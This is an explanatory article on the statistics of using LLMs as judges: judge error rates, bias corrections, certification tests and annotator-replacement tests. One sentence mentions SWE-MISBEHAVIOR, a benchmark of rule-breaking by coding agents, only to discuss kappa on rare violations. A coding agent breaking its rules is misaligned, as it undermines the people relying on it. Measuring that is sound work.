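# Using LLMs as judges of other models: error rates, sample sizes and statistical guarantees

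## What an LLM judge measures and the two kinds of error

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the outputs of another model. The person running the evaluation supplies a question, one or two answers and an instruction, and the judge returns a label from a short list. In pass/fail grading, also called pointwise grading, the judge labels one output at a time as correct or incorrect, or as safe or unsafe. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers to the same question. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Developers use judges' labels to rank models on leaderboards, train new models, and decide whether a model is ready for release.

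Cost explains most of the shift away from human graders. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scored 2,000 answers with two judge models for $77.81 and put the price of human annotation at $5,000 to $7,500. LLM judges also match expert preferences fairly well. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models released up to April 2026. On MT-Bench, a standard set of answer pairs with expert preferences, the judges picked the experts' choice in 79% to 85% of the pairs that were not ties. People agree with one another 81% to 82% of the time on that benchmark.

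A judge that is right five times in six still gives a misleading total if it makes one kind of error more often than the other, and grading more outputs does not correct this.

### Known sources of judge error

The best-documented bias is position bias, a preference for the answer in a particular slot. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first slot's share of wins strayed from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The Qwen model also repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so a judge can be consistent and still biased. Length bias looks weaker than it did in studies from 2023, though the evidence is mixed. In the same experiments, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 for every judge, but this result comes from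 a single prompt template. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models and found that most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers may really be better. Yang and colleagues therefore looked only at pairs of answers whose quality scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of ten. Across 20 models, the more capable ones did not show less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. Two LLM judges supplied the quality scores, so the measurement relies on the same kind of tool it is testing. On deliberately hard cases, human experts agreed 79.8% of the time with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal in quality.

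The wording of the instruction also affects a judge's verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two phrasings of the same request. Rewording lowered agreement by 0.181 on one-to-five coherence ratings and by 0.057 on yes/no factuality questions, beyond each judge's disagreement with itself when an identical prompt was repeated. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each pair of answers, and 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority. That rate is probably high for ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality and shuffled their order between trials.

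More worryingly, judges may not follow the grading criterion at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with written grading rubrics, by reversing the meaning of the rubric and leaving the answer unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Some of these failures may be due to faulty rubrics, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed versions.

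### Terms and coding

People disagree too, so the true label of an output is defined as the verdict of whatever human procedure the evaluators have agreed on, such as one expert or a majority of three. The label is 1 if the output has the property being counted, and 0 otherwise. Five quantities are defined from this label.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True rate, θ | Share of outputs whose true label is 1 |
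| Judge's rate, p | Share of outputs that the judge labels 1 |
| True positive rate, TPR | How often the judge outputs 1 when the true label is 1 |
| False positive rate, FPR | How often the judge outputs 1 when the true label is 0 |
| Youden's J | TPR − FPR |

Medical writers call TPR the sensitivity and 1 − FPR the specificity. The false negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR, the share of true 1s that the judge labels 0. J equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. A negative J means the judge does worse than chance, and swapping its labels would improve it.

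Papers differ in what the label 1 means. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use 1 for a failure because they want to certify that a model rarely fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use 1 for a correct answer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give win rates as their example, where 1 means that a human prefers the first response. Anyone using a number from one of these papers in another has to convert it. Swapping the labels turns θ into 1 − θ, and the new TPR is 1 minus the old FPR, while the new FPR is 1 minus the old TPR. For example, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 for "correct" has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1 for "failure", with J equal to 0.6 in both cases.

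### From the true rate to the judge's rate

The judge's 1s come from two places. Some fall on outputs whose true label is 1, which make up a share θ of the total, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of these. The rest fall on outputs whose true label is 0, a share 1 − θ, of which the judge wrongly marks a fraction FPR. Adding the two (the law of total probability) gives

p = TPR·θ + FPR·(1 − θ) = FPR + J·θ.

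As the true rate rises from 0 to 1, the judge's rate rises linearly from FPR to TPR. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that J is the slope of this line. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) extends the identity to win rates, where p is the rate at which the judge prefers a model and θ is the rate at which people do. The identity holds exactly, provided TPR and FPR describe this judge on these outputs. Both may well differ for another model's outputs or another prompt.

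Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, where a label of 1 means a correct answer. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge is expected to mark a share p = 0.3 + 0.6·θ as correct.

| True share correct (θ) | Share the judge marks correct (p) | Bias (p − θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
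| 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The judge overestimates the accuracy of weak models and underestimates that of strong ones. When true accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, measured accuracy rises only from 60% to 84%. The bias changes sign at a true accuracy of θ = FPR / (FPR + FNR), here 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. At that accuracy, 750 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge wrongly rejects 75 of them. It also wrongly accepts 75 of the 250 incorrect answers. These errors cancel, so the measured accuracy is right even though the judge has mislabelled 150 answers.

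False positives inflate the judged rate most when a property is rare, because nearly all the outputs lack the property and could be wrongly flagged. In Collot and colleagues' study, one judge of policy violations had a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.15, and the true violation rate was 8.3%. The identity then gives a judged rate of about 20%, more than double the true rate.

Collecting more judge labels does not close the gap between p and θ. Evaluators usually report a rate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain its target in 95% of repeated samples. For an interval built from raw judge labels, that target is p. If the judge in the table grades a model that is right half the time, θ is 0.50 and p is 0.60. With 100 judge labels, a typical interval runs from 0.50 to 0.70, and across repeated samples it contains the true 0.50 a little under half the time. With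 10,000 labels, it runs from 0.59 to 0.61 and almost never contains 0.50. A reader who takes a narrow interval as a sign of quality will trust the second result more, even though the interval has narrowed around the wrong value.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with screening tests for disease, which also return a yes or no with known kinds of error. The share of people who test positive is not the share who are ill. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence and gave an adjustment that amounts to solving the identity above for θ. The result, (p − FPR) / J, is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The paper also argued that a procedure should be called a "test" only if it beats chance, meaning J is above 0. When J = 0, p equals FPR whatever the true rate is, so p gives no information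 about θ.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the adjustment to HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve of 225 women tested positive, or 5.3%. Even though the rapid test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected prevalence is only 2.4%, so more than half of the positives were probably false. The standard error of the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because the validation study checked specificity on only 32 uninfected people, too few to estimate it precisely.

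### A certification test

Many evaluations end in a decision as well as a number. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its failure rate θ is below a limit τ of 10%, where 1 now means a failure. Feng and colleagues treat this decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, the claim that the evidence has to overturn, is that the model is not good enough (θ ≥ τ), so rejecting it certifies the model.

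Such a test can make two kinds of error. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means certifying a model that fails too often. This may put an unsafe system into use. A Type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which means holding back a model that was good enough. The evaluator fixes a significance level α in advance, often 5%, as the largest Type I error rate the test is meant to allow. Power is the chance of certifying a model that is good enough, and equals 1 minus the Type II error rate.

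In a simpler case without the judge, people label 100 randomly drawn outputs and find four failures. If the true failure rate were exactly 10%, the probability of four or fewer failures would be 0.024. This is the p-value (unrelated to the judge's rate p), the probability of a result at least this favourable if the null hypothesis were true. It is calculated at the 10% limit, where a bad model is most likely to pass. Since 0.024 is below 0.05, the evaluator certifies the model. An exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, which also lies below the limit. With five failures, the p-value would have been 0.058 and the evaluator would not have certified the model.

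Under the rule "certify at four failures or fewer", a model's chance of passing depends heavily on its true failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 2% passes 95% of the time, but one with a rate of 5%, half the limit, passes only 44% of the time. A refusal to certify is therefore weak evidence that a model's failure rate is over the limit.

### Errors of the judge and errors of the test

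FPR and FNR measure how often the judge mislabels single outputs, while Type I and Type II error rates measure how often the evaluator draws the wrong conclusion about the model from the full set of labels. The two are easy to confuse, partly because statisticians also call a Type I error a "false positive".

| Error | What goes wrong | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's false positive | A good output counts as a failure | One output |
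| Judge's false negative | A failure counts as a good output | One output |
| Type I error | A model at or above the limit gets certified | The model |
| Type II error | A model below the limit does not | The model |

In certification, when a label of 1 means failure, the usual pairing of false positives with Type I errors and false negatives with Type II errors is reversed. The judge's false negatives are missed failures, which make the evaluator more likely to commit a Type I error, while its false positives are reported failures that didn't happen, which make a Type II error more likely.

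The two kinds of error also differ in size. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.01, and a model fails 12% of the time when the limit is 10%. The judge mislabels fewer than 6% of the outputs, but it labels only 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.12, or 8.1%, as failures, which is under the limit. If an evaluator treats these labels as true and tests at α = 5%, adding labels makes wrongly certifying the model more likely: it happens about 9% of the time with 100 labels, about 67% with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

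A judge that is only slightly too strict can cause the opposite error and reject a very good model. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a model that fails 2% of the time gets a judged failure rate of 11.6%. On 100 outputs, its chance of passing drops from 95% to under 1%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows the same confusion on real data, in a test for differences between groups. Six judge models scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and their scores were averaged. On a random subset of 30 essays per topic, the averaged scores agreed with trained human raters at a level conventionally called "substantial". A test of whether the four topics differed in quality gave a p-value of 0.00019 on the judges' scores. The same test on human scores for the same essays gave 0.47, which is no sign of a difference. The judges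 had mainly overrated one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and this bias appeared in the test as a difference in essay quality. Arawjo cites published papers in AI, language processing and human–computer interaction that run their tests on raw judge scores, often after reporting good agreement with people.

### Two strengths of guarantee

A valid test has a guarantee, either finite-sample or asymptotic, that its Type I error rate stays at or below α. A finite-sample guarantee holds at the sample size used, whether that is 30 labels or 3,000. An asymptotic guarantee holds only in the limit. The error rate approaches α as the sample grows, but at any given size it may exceed α by an amount the theory alone does not determine.

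The certification example has a finite-sample guarantee because the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of each number of failures. A model exactly at the limit would be wrongly certified 2.4% of the time under the rule of four failures or fewer. A common shortcut is to replace the binomial with a normal curve, which is accurate for large samples. With 100 labels, this puts the cut-off at 5.07%, so a model with five failures would pass, and the actual Type I error rate at the limit is 5.8% instead of the intended 5%. The excess is small here, but it can grow when failures are rare or labels are few, and safety evaluations often have both problems.

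Using a judge makes the distinction harder to check, because TPR and FPR are themselves estimated from a limited number of human labels. Feng and colleagues describe the guarantee for their judge-based test as finite-sample, although its cut-off uses a quantile of the normal distribution, which is a large-sample tool. Both kinds of guarantee also assume that the outputs are a random sample of what the model will produce in use. If the evaluator drew them from easier questions, the error rate can exceed α at any sample size.

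## Choosing the claim and checking the judge against human labels

A significance test caps the Type I error rate at α but does not cap the Type II error rate. Evaluators should therefore make the null hypothesis the situation in which acting on the claim would do the most harm. For a safety certificate, the null hypothesis is "the model is unsafe".

Reversing the hypotheses changes many verdicts. In the earlier example, with 100 human-labelled outputs, a limit of 10% and an α of 5%, an evaluator whose null is "unsafe" certifies the model at four failures or fewer. If the null is "safe", the evaluator blocks the release only at 16 failures or more, so a model with 5 to 15 failures is released under this null but not under the other. A "safe" null also makes it easier for an unsafe model to pass when the sample is small. Three failures in ten outputs give a p-value of 0.07, so the evaluator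 would not block a model with an observed failure rate of 30%.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Cost of a Type I error |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below the limit τ | θ ≥ τ | An unsafe model goes into use |
| The new model is better than the old one | The new model is no better | The developer switches models, or publishes a gain, for nothing |
| The new model is not worse by more than δ | It is worse by δ or more | The developer accepts a loss that matters |
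| The two models are equivalent to within δ | Their rates differ by δ or more | Users treat different models as interchangeable |

An equivalence claim needs the tolerance δ because no finite sample can rule out a very small difference. Failing to find a significant difference does not establish equivalence. Suppose people grade 200 answers from each of two models and find 80% and 78% correct. The difference is far from significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to +10 percentage points. To claim equivalence within 5 points, the evaluator runs two one-sided tests and must reject both a difference of −5 or lower and a difference of +5 or higher. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies inside the tolerance. Here that interval runs from −4.7 to +8.7, so the claim fails. The evaluator has to fix δ before seeing the data, because any result fits within some tolerance.

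If only a drop in quality matters, as when a developer switches to a cheaper model, one of the two tests is enough. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

### Drawing the calibration set

The calibration set consists of the outputs that both people and the judge label. It is safest to draw it at random from the outputs under evaluation. Arawjo recommends drawing separately within each model or condition. If the models all answer the same questions, people should label every model's answer to each sampled question.

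A random sample supports every method in the later sections, but it contains few examples of a rare label. If 5% of outputs are failures, a random sample of 200 outputs includes about ten failures. A TPR of 0.8 estimated from ten failures has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. If the 200 labeled outputs are instead 100 failures and 100 good outputs, the margin falls to about 8 points.

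A sample balanced by true label in this way gives good estimates of TPR and FPR, so it suits methods that use only those two rates from the calibration set, such as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and the certification test of Feng and colleagues. It does not suit prediction-powered inference (PPI), which subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from the judge's positive rate on all outputs.

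For example, suppose the true failure rate is 5% and the judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1. On average, the judge labels 13.5% of all outputs as failures, an error of +8.5 points. On a balanced set, where the true rate is 50%, it labels 45% as failures on average, an error of −5 points. Subtracting the balanced-set error from the raw 13.5% gives 18.5%, which is further from the true rate of 5%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator recovers the true rate: (0.135 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 5%.

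| Use | Random sample | Balanced by true label |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, FPR and Youden's J | Yes, but imprecise for a rare label | Yes |
| Rogan–Gladen estimator and tests built on TPR and FPR | Yes | Yes |
| PPI | Yes | No |
| Raw agreement and kappa on these outputs | Yes | No |

The practical obstacle is that nobody knows the true labels until people assign them. Collot and colleagues note that discarding surplus examples of the common label wastes expensive human work. They also note that a good set needs responses from several models, because a judge's errors can depend on which model wrote the response.

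Balancing the sample by the judge's label instead is a shortcut that biases the estimated TPR and FPR unless the evaluator weights the human labels. With the same judge and 10,000 outputs, suppose people check 100 outputs that the judge flagged and 100 that it did not. They will find about 30 true failures among the flagged outputs and one among the rest. Calculating the rates directly from these 200 labels gives a TPR of about 0.96 and an FPR of about 0.42, when the real values are 0.8 and 0.1. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each label by the number of outputs it represents, here 13.5 for a flagged output and 86.5 for an unflagged one. The corrected TPR is still very imprecise because it depends heavily on the single missed failure.

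Labelling whatever looks suspicious is worse, because the weights needed to correct for that selection are unknown. Arawjo simulated this kind of selection with PPI-corrected tests at a 5% significance level. The paired t-test's false positive rate still averaged 5.4%, but it reached 22% in the worst scenario. The Friedman test, which compares several conditions by rank, had a false positive rate of 59% in its worst scenario, compared with 12% under random labelling.

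### Choosing the judge on separate data

Evaluators usually try several judge models and prompts before settling on one. If they use the same labels to pick the winner and to measure its quality, they will overestimate that quality. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, their errors are independent, and the evaluator scores each on the same 50 outputs. The highest score will be about 90% on average. In practice, prompts for the same model share many errors, which makes the overestimate smaller but does not remove it.

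The same problem affects any later correction, because the correction uses the calibration set to estimate how often the judge is wrong. Arawjo counts even informal changes, such as reading through disagreements and adjusting the prompt, as a breach of the separation. Collot and colleagues likewise say that an evaluator who chooses the cut-off for the judge's score to maximise J needs separate labelled data for that choice.

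An evaluator with too few labels to split can instead correct for the search if they fixed the list of candidates in advance. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and an α of 5%, each gets 0.25%, which makes a one-sided margin of error about 1.7 times as wide. Such a correction doesn't work for open-ended prompt editing, because nobody can count the prompts the evaluator would have tried if the labels had come out differently. The evaluator then needs a fresh random sample.

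### Measures of judge quality

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge's label matches the human one. It depends heavily on how common each label is. If 95% of outputs are good, a judge that labels everything "good" agrees with the human labels 95% of the time but detects no failures. A judge that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the good outputs agrees only 90% of the time.

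Cohen's kappa, κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), corrects for the agreement expected by chance. P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement two raters would reach if each labelled at random at their own overall rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, which equals (J + 1) / 2.

| Judge | Share of failures | Raw agreement | κ | Correlation | J | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
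| Labels everything "good" | 5% | 0.95 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0.50 |
| TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Kappa can be used to detect the useless judge, but it also falls from 0.80 to 0.43 when failures become rarer, even though the judge's error rates have not changed. The correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones falls too, while J and balanced accuracy stay the same.

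Safety evaluations often have such skewed labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa for this reason. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types. The paper attributes the low values to the rarity of those violations, since raw agreement was high, but rarity is only part of the explanation. For yes/no labels, kappa has the same sign as J, so rarity can shrink a positive kappa towards zero but cannot make it negative. The judge was therefore no better than chance at finding the rare violations in that sample, although there were probably too few of them to tell whether it would do better on a larger sample.

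Kappa can also differ from raw agreement for reasons other than chance. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Their agreement figure excludes pairs that the experts called ties, while kappa appears to include them, which probably explains much of the gap. They also found that a judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, a set of harder questions with objectively correct answers. Evaluators therefore need to check a judge on their own task.

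Collot and colleagues recommend choosing between judges by balanced accuracy, because a true difference between two models appears in the judge's rates multiplied by J. They compare the judge of policy violations described earlier, Judge A, with a Judge B that has a TPR of 0.57 and an FPR of 0.08. B has the higher raw accuracy, 90% against 85%, but a true difference of 10 points between models would appear as 4.9 points under B and 6.1 under A. In their simulation of 100,000 choices among three random judges, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw accuracy. Many of the simulated judges were worse than chance, so the advantage may be smaller among judges that people would consider using.

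J measures how much of a true difference between two models shows up in the judge's labels, but not how much those labels vary. In another example from Collot and colleagues, 20% of outputs are violations. Judge A has a TPR of 0.25 and an FPR of 0.025, while Judge B has a TPR of 0.20 and an FPR of 0. They prefer A because its J is 0.225, compared with 0.20 for B. However, B's labels vary less from output to output, and their correlation with the true labels is 0.41, compared with 0.35 for A. B would therefore need about a quarter fewer outputs to detect the same small difference between two models. Balanced accuracy is the better guide unless judge labels are scarce, in which case correlation matters more.

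On a rating scale, correlation can be perfect even when every score is wrong. For example, a judge that rates every answer one point above the human score correlates perfectly with the human scores.

No single number shows whether a judge tends to accept too much or reject too much. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short answers against ten-point checklists. It was wrong on 4.7% of the checklist points overall, but it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. A pass mark based on these verdicts would let through too many answers. Evaluators should therefore report TPR and FPR separately, whichever summary they use to choose the judge.

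Zhu also tested whether reliability statistics that need no human labels could replace this check. One common statistic, KR-20, measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers. It was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on error-free ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing only the mix of answers moved it from 0.01 to 0.68. Such a statistic depends on both the answers and the judge, so it can't show how accurate the judge is.

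### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures has a natural pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes/no test that compares the judge with individual people. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. It works as follows.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate how closely the judge agrees with the remaining annotators, and how closely the omitted annotator does. For categories, the score is the share of remaining annotators who gave the same label.
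2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge scores at least as well as the omitted annotator, and the share on which the annotator scores at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the judge's share falls short of the annotator's by ε or more, where ε is a tolerance that reflects how much cheaper the judge is. The test is a paired t-test, or a rank-based test with fewer than 30 items.
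4. Repeat for every annotator and correct the p-values for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. This limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, and allows for the fact that the tests share annotators.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators for whom the test rejects the null. The judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

The choice of tolerance, ε, can determine whether the judge passes. Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than an annotator on 10, worse on 18, and equally well on 72. The judge then does at least as well as the annotator on a share of 0.82, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 0.90. With ε = 0.2, the p-value is about 0.012, and if all three annotators give this result, the judge passes with a winning rate of 1, even though each annotator did better than the judge on more items than they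 did worse. With ε = 0.1, the p-value is 0.35 and the judge fails. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. This makes it easier for a judge to replace experts than crowd workers, which evaluators may not want for a safety decision.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten data sets. With a plain prompt, all six passed on restaurant star ratings and none passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time.

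The test assumes that the same annotators label a common set of items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes all three inventors of the original test, removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's label. The judge passes if the evidence shows that the swap increases disagreement among the three labels by less than 10%. This is a non-inferiority test, chosen because an equivalence test would reject a judge that agrees with people better than they agree with each other.

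Newer models still often fail. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set. Counting each judge's best prompt raised this to 95, though part of the rise may be luck, since every extra prompt is another chance to pass. On a set of images with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 judge–prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate judges, but it comes from a single data set with very high human agreement. A pass means little when people barely agree, because in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2.

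A pass justifies using the judge in place of one more annotator from the same pool, on the same kind of item. It does not justify using the judge to estimate a rate or compare groups, although Calderon and colleagues write that after a pass "researchers can confidently rely on the LLM's annotations for their work". Suppose half of all outputs are failures and each annotator mislabels 10% of outputs, equally in both directions. The errors cancel, so each annotator's labels give a failure rate of about 50%. A judge that catches every failure but flags 16% of good outputs is wrong only 8% of the time. It is more accurate than every annotator and will pass with enough items, but its labels give a failure rate of 58%. Comparing the judge with people also cannot reveal a bias they share.

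### Tests on raw judge scores

A comparison between groups also requires that the judge's errors be unrelated to the groups. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of a clinical study in which a model detects adverse events in patients' records. The estimated treatment effect is biased if the model's errors differ between treated and untreated patients, even if the model is accurate overall.

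Arawjo simulated how often tests on raw judge scores produce false findings. The simulated groups had no true difference, so every significant result was a false positive. Some judges were unbiased, while others favoured one group by up to 0.30 standard deviations. At a 5% significance level, nine standard tests on the raw scores gave false positives 15% to 17% of the time on average. Versions of the tests corrected with prediction-powered inference (PPI) averaged 4.4% to 5.3%.

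With real judges on four data sets, the raw rates were 57% to 97%, and the corrected rates were 4.3% to 5.9%. The raw rates are close to a worst case because Arawjo used a different judge model to score each group, so any systematic difference between the judges appeared as a difference between the groups. Most studies use the same judge throughout.

Judges that agreed well with people could still produce these errors. On five-point ratings, the false-positive rate was highest when weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, was around 0.80 to 0.90. The rate returned to 5% only when kappa was above 0.99. On continuous scores, it rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human scores. For yes/no labels, it fell as kappa rose, but was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

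This happens because agreement measures respond mostly to random noise, while false positives come from bias. Suppose a judge scores 200 outputs from each of two equally good models, true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge favours one model by 0.15. Only the judge's random noise varies in the table below.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correlation with true scores | Standard error of the difference | False-positive rate |
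|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 30% |

Reducing the noise raises the correlation and shrinks the standard error, so the same bias of 0.15 is more likely to look significant. On rating scales, this risk eventually falls again, probably because a score with a small bias and almost no noise rounds to the correct rating. With yes/no labels, by contrast, high agreement limits the bias, because the bias in a judged rate cannot exceed the share of mislabelled outputs.

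These results don't justify choosing a noisier judge. The simulations held bias fixed while noise varied, but in practice a judge that agrees better with people may well be less biased too. When Arawjo removed the bias, the false-positive rate stayed at 5% at every level of agreement.

The essay study described earlier, in which judges found differences between four topics that human raters did not, shows how easily a careful researcher could miss the problem. In early testing, the judges' average score correlated at 0.76 with human scores. On the essays that people then rated, agreement was "substantial", with a weighted kappa of 0.66. Tests on the judges' raw scores found significant differences in three of the six pairs of topics, but a PPI-corrected test using the same human ratings found no significant difference (p = 0.31).

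Arawjo repeated the study 300 times, each time drawing a random set of essays for people to rate. The median kappa was 0.63, which would have reassured a typical researcher. The raw-score result was the same every time because it does not use the human ratings. The corrected analysis led to a reported difference in 3.7% of draws, the same share as an analysis of the human ratings alone. Arawjo therefore uses agreement to check whether a judge is informative enough to be worth using, and applies the correction however high the agreement is. Even perfect agreement on 30 outputs is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

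*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found a similar problem in regressions on text labelled by language models. Without correction, false-positive rates were 30% to 38%, and adding some human labels to the model's labels did not help. One correction method brought the rate back to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But with 1,000 human labels, analysing only those labels gave the best balance between false positives and missed or reversed effects. An evaluator who already has that many may therefore gain little from a judge.

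## Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

A test on raw judge labels compares the failure rate p in those labels with τ, the limit the evaluator chose for the model's actual failure rate θ. Feng and colleagues adjust the limit and leave the judge's labels unchanged, a method they call noisy hypothesis testing. The evaluator calculates the rate the judge's labels would show for a model whose actual failure rate is exactly τ, and certifies a model only if its rate in the judge's labels is clearly lower.

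### The test step by step

Since p = FPR + J·θ, the judge's rate rises with the failure rate as long as the judge is better than chance (J > 0). The null hypothesis θ ≥ τ is therefore equivalent to p ≥ p0, where

p0 = FPR + J·τ = τ·TPR + (1 − τ)·FPR.

The evaluator does not know TPR and FPR and has to estimate them, so the test runs as follows.

1. The evaluator estimates both rates on the calibration set of m outputs, in which people have found m1 failures and m0 passes.
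2. The evaluator puts these estimates and the limit τ into the formula for p0.
3. The judge labels n further outputs from the same model, usually many more than m. The share it flags is the estimate of p.
4. The evaluator calculates the threshold

   c = p0 − z·√[ p0(1 − p0)/n + τ²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m1 + (1 − τ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m0 ],

   where z is 1.645 for a significance level of 5%.
5. If the judge's rate is below c, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and certifies the model.

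(Feng and colleagues write α for the limit and ζ for the significance level, which is easy to trip over when comparing formulas.)

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the judge's rate and the estimated p0. Both numbers vary from sample to sample, so their variances add.

| Term under the root | Where the uncertainty comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| p0(1 − p0)/n | The judge has labelled only n outputs | More judge labels |
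| τ²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m1 | The TPR estimate rests on m1 failures | More human-labelled failures |
| (1 − τ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m0 | The FPR estimate rests on m0 passes | More human-labelled passes |

The factors τ² and (1 − τ)² appear because p0 is an average of TPR and FPR with weights τ and 1 − τ, and multiplying an estimate by a constant multiplies its variance by the constant squared. The confidence interval of Lee and colleagues contains the same three terms, with the estimated rate in place of τ. Dividing everything by J expresses the test in terms of the Rogan–Gladen estimate, so the evaluator certifies the model if this corrected failure rate is at least 1.645 standard errors below the limit.

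### An example with 400 human labels

Suppose the limit is 10%, and people label 400 outputs and find 20 failures. The judge flags 18 of the 20 failures and 19 of the 380 passes. The estimated TPR is 0.90 and the estimated FPR is 0.05, so J is 0.85. A model exactly at the limit would get a judged rate of p0 = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.135.

The judge then labels 10,000 more outputs. The three variance terms are:

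| Source | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate, from 10,000 labels | 0.0000117 | 7.4% |
| TPR, from 20 failures | 0.0000450 | 28.5% |
| FPR, from 380 passes | 0.0001013 | 64.1% |

The variances sum to 0.000158, so the standard error is 0.0126 and the threshold is 0.135 − 1.645 × 0.0126, or about 0.114. If the judge flags 925 of the 10,000 outputs, its rate of 0.0925 is below the threshold and the evaluator certifies the model. After correcting for the judge's errors, the estimated failure rate is (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5%.

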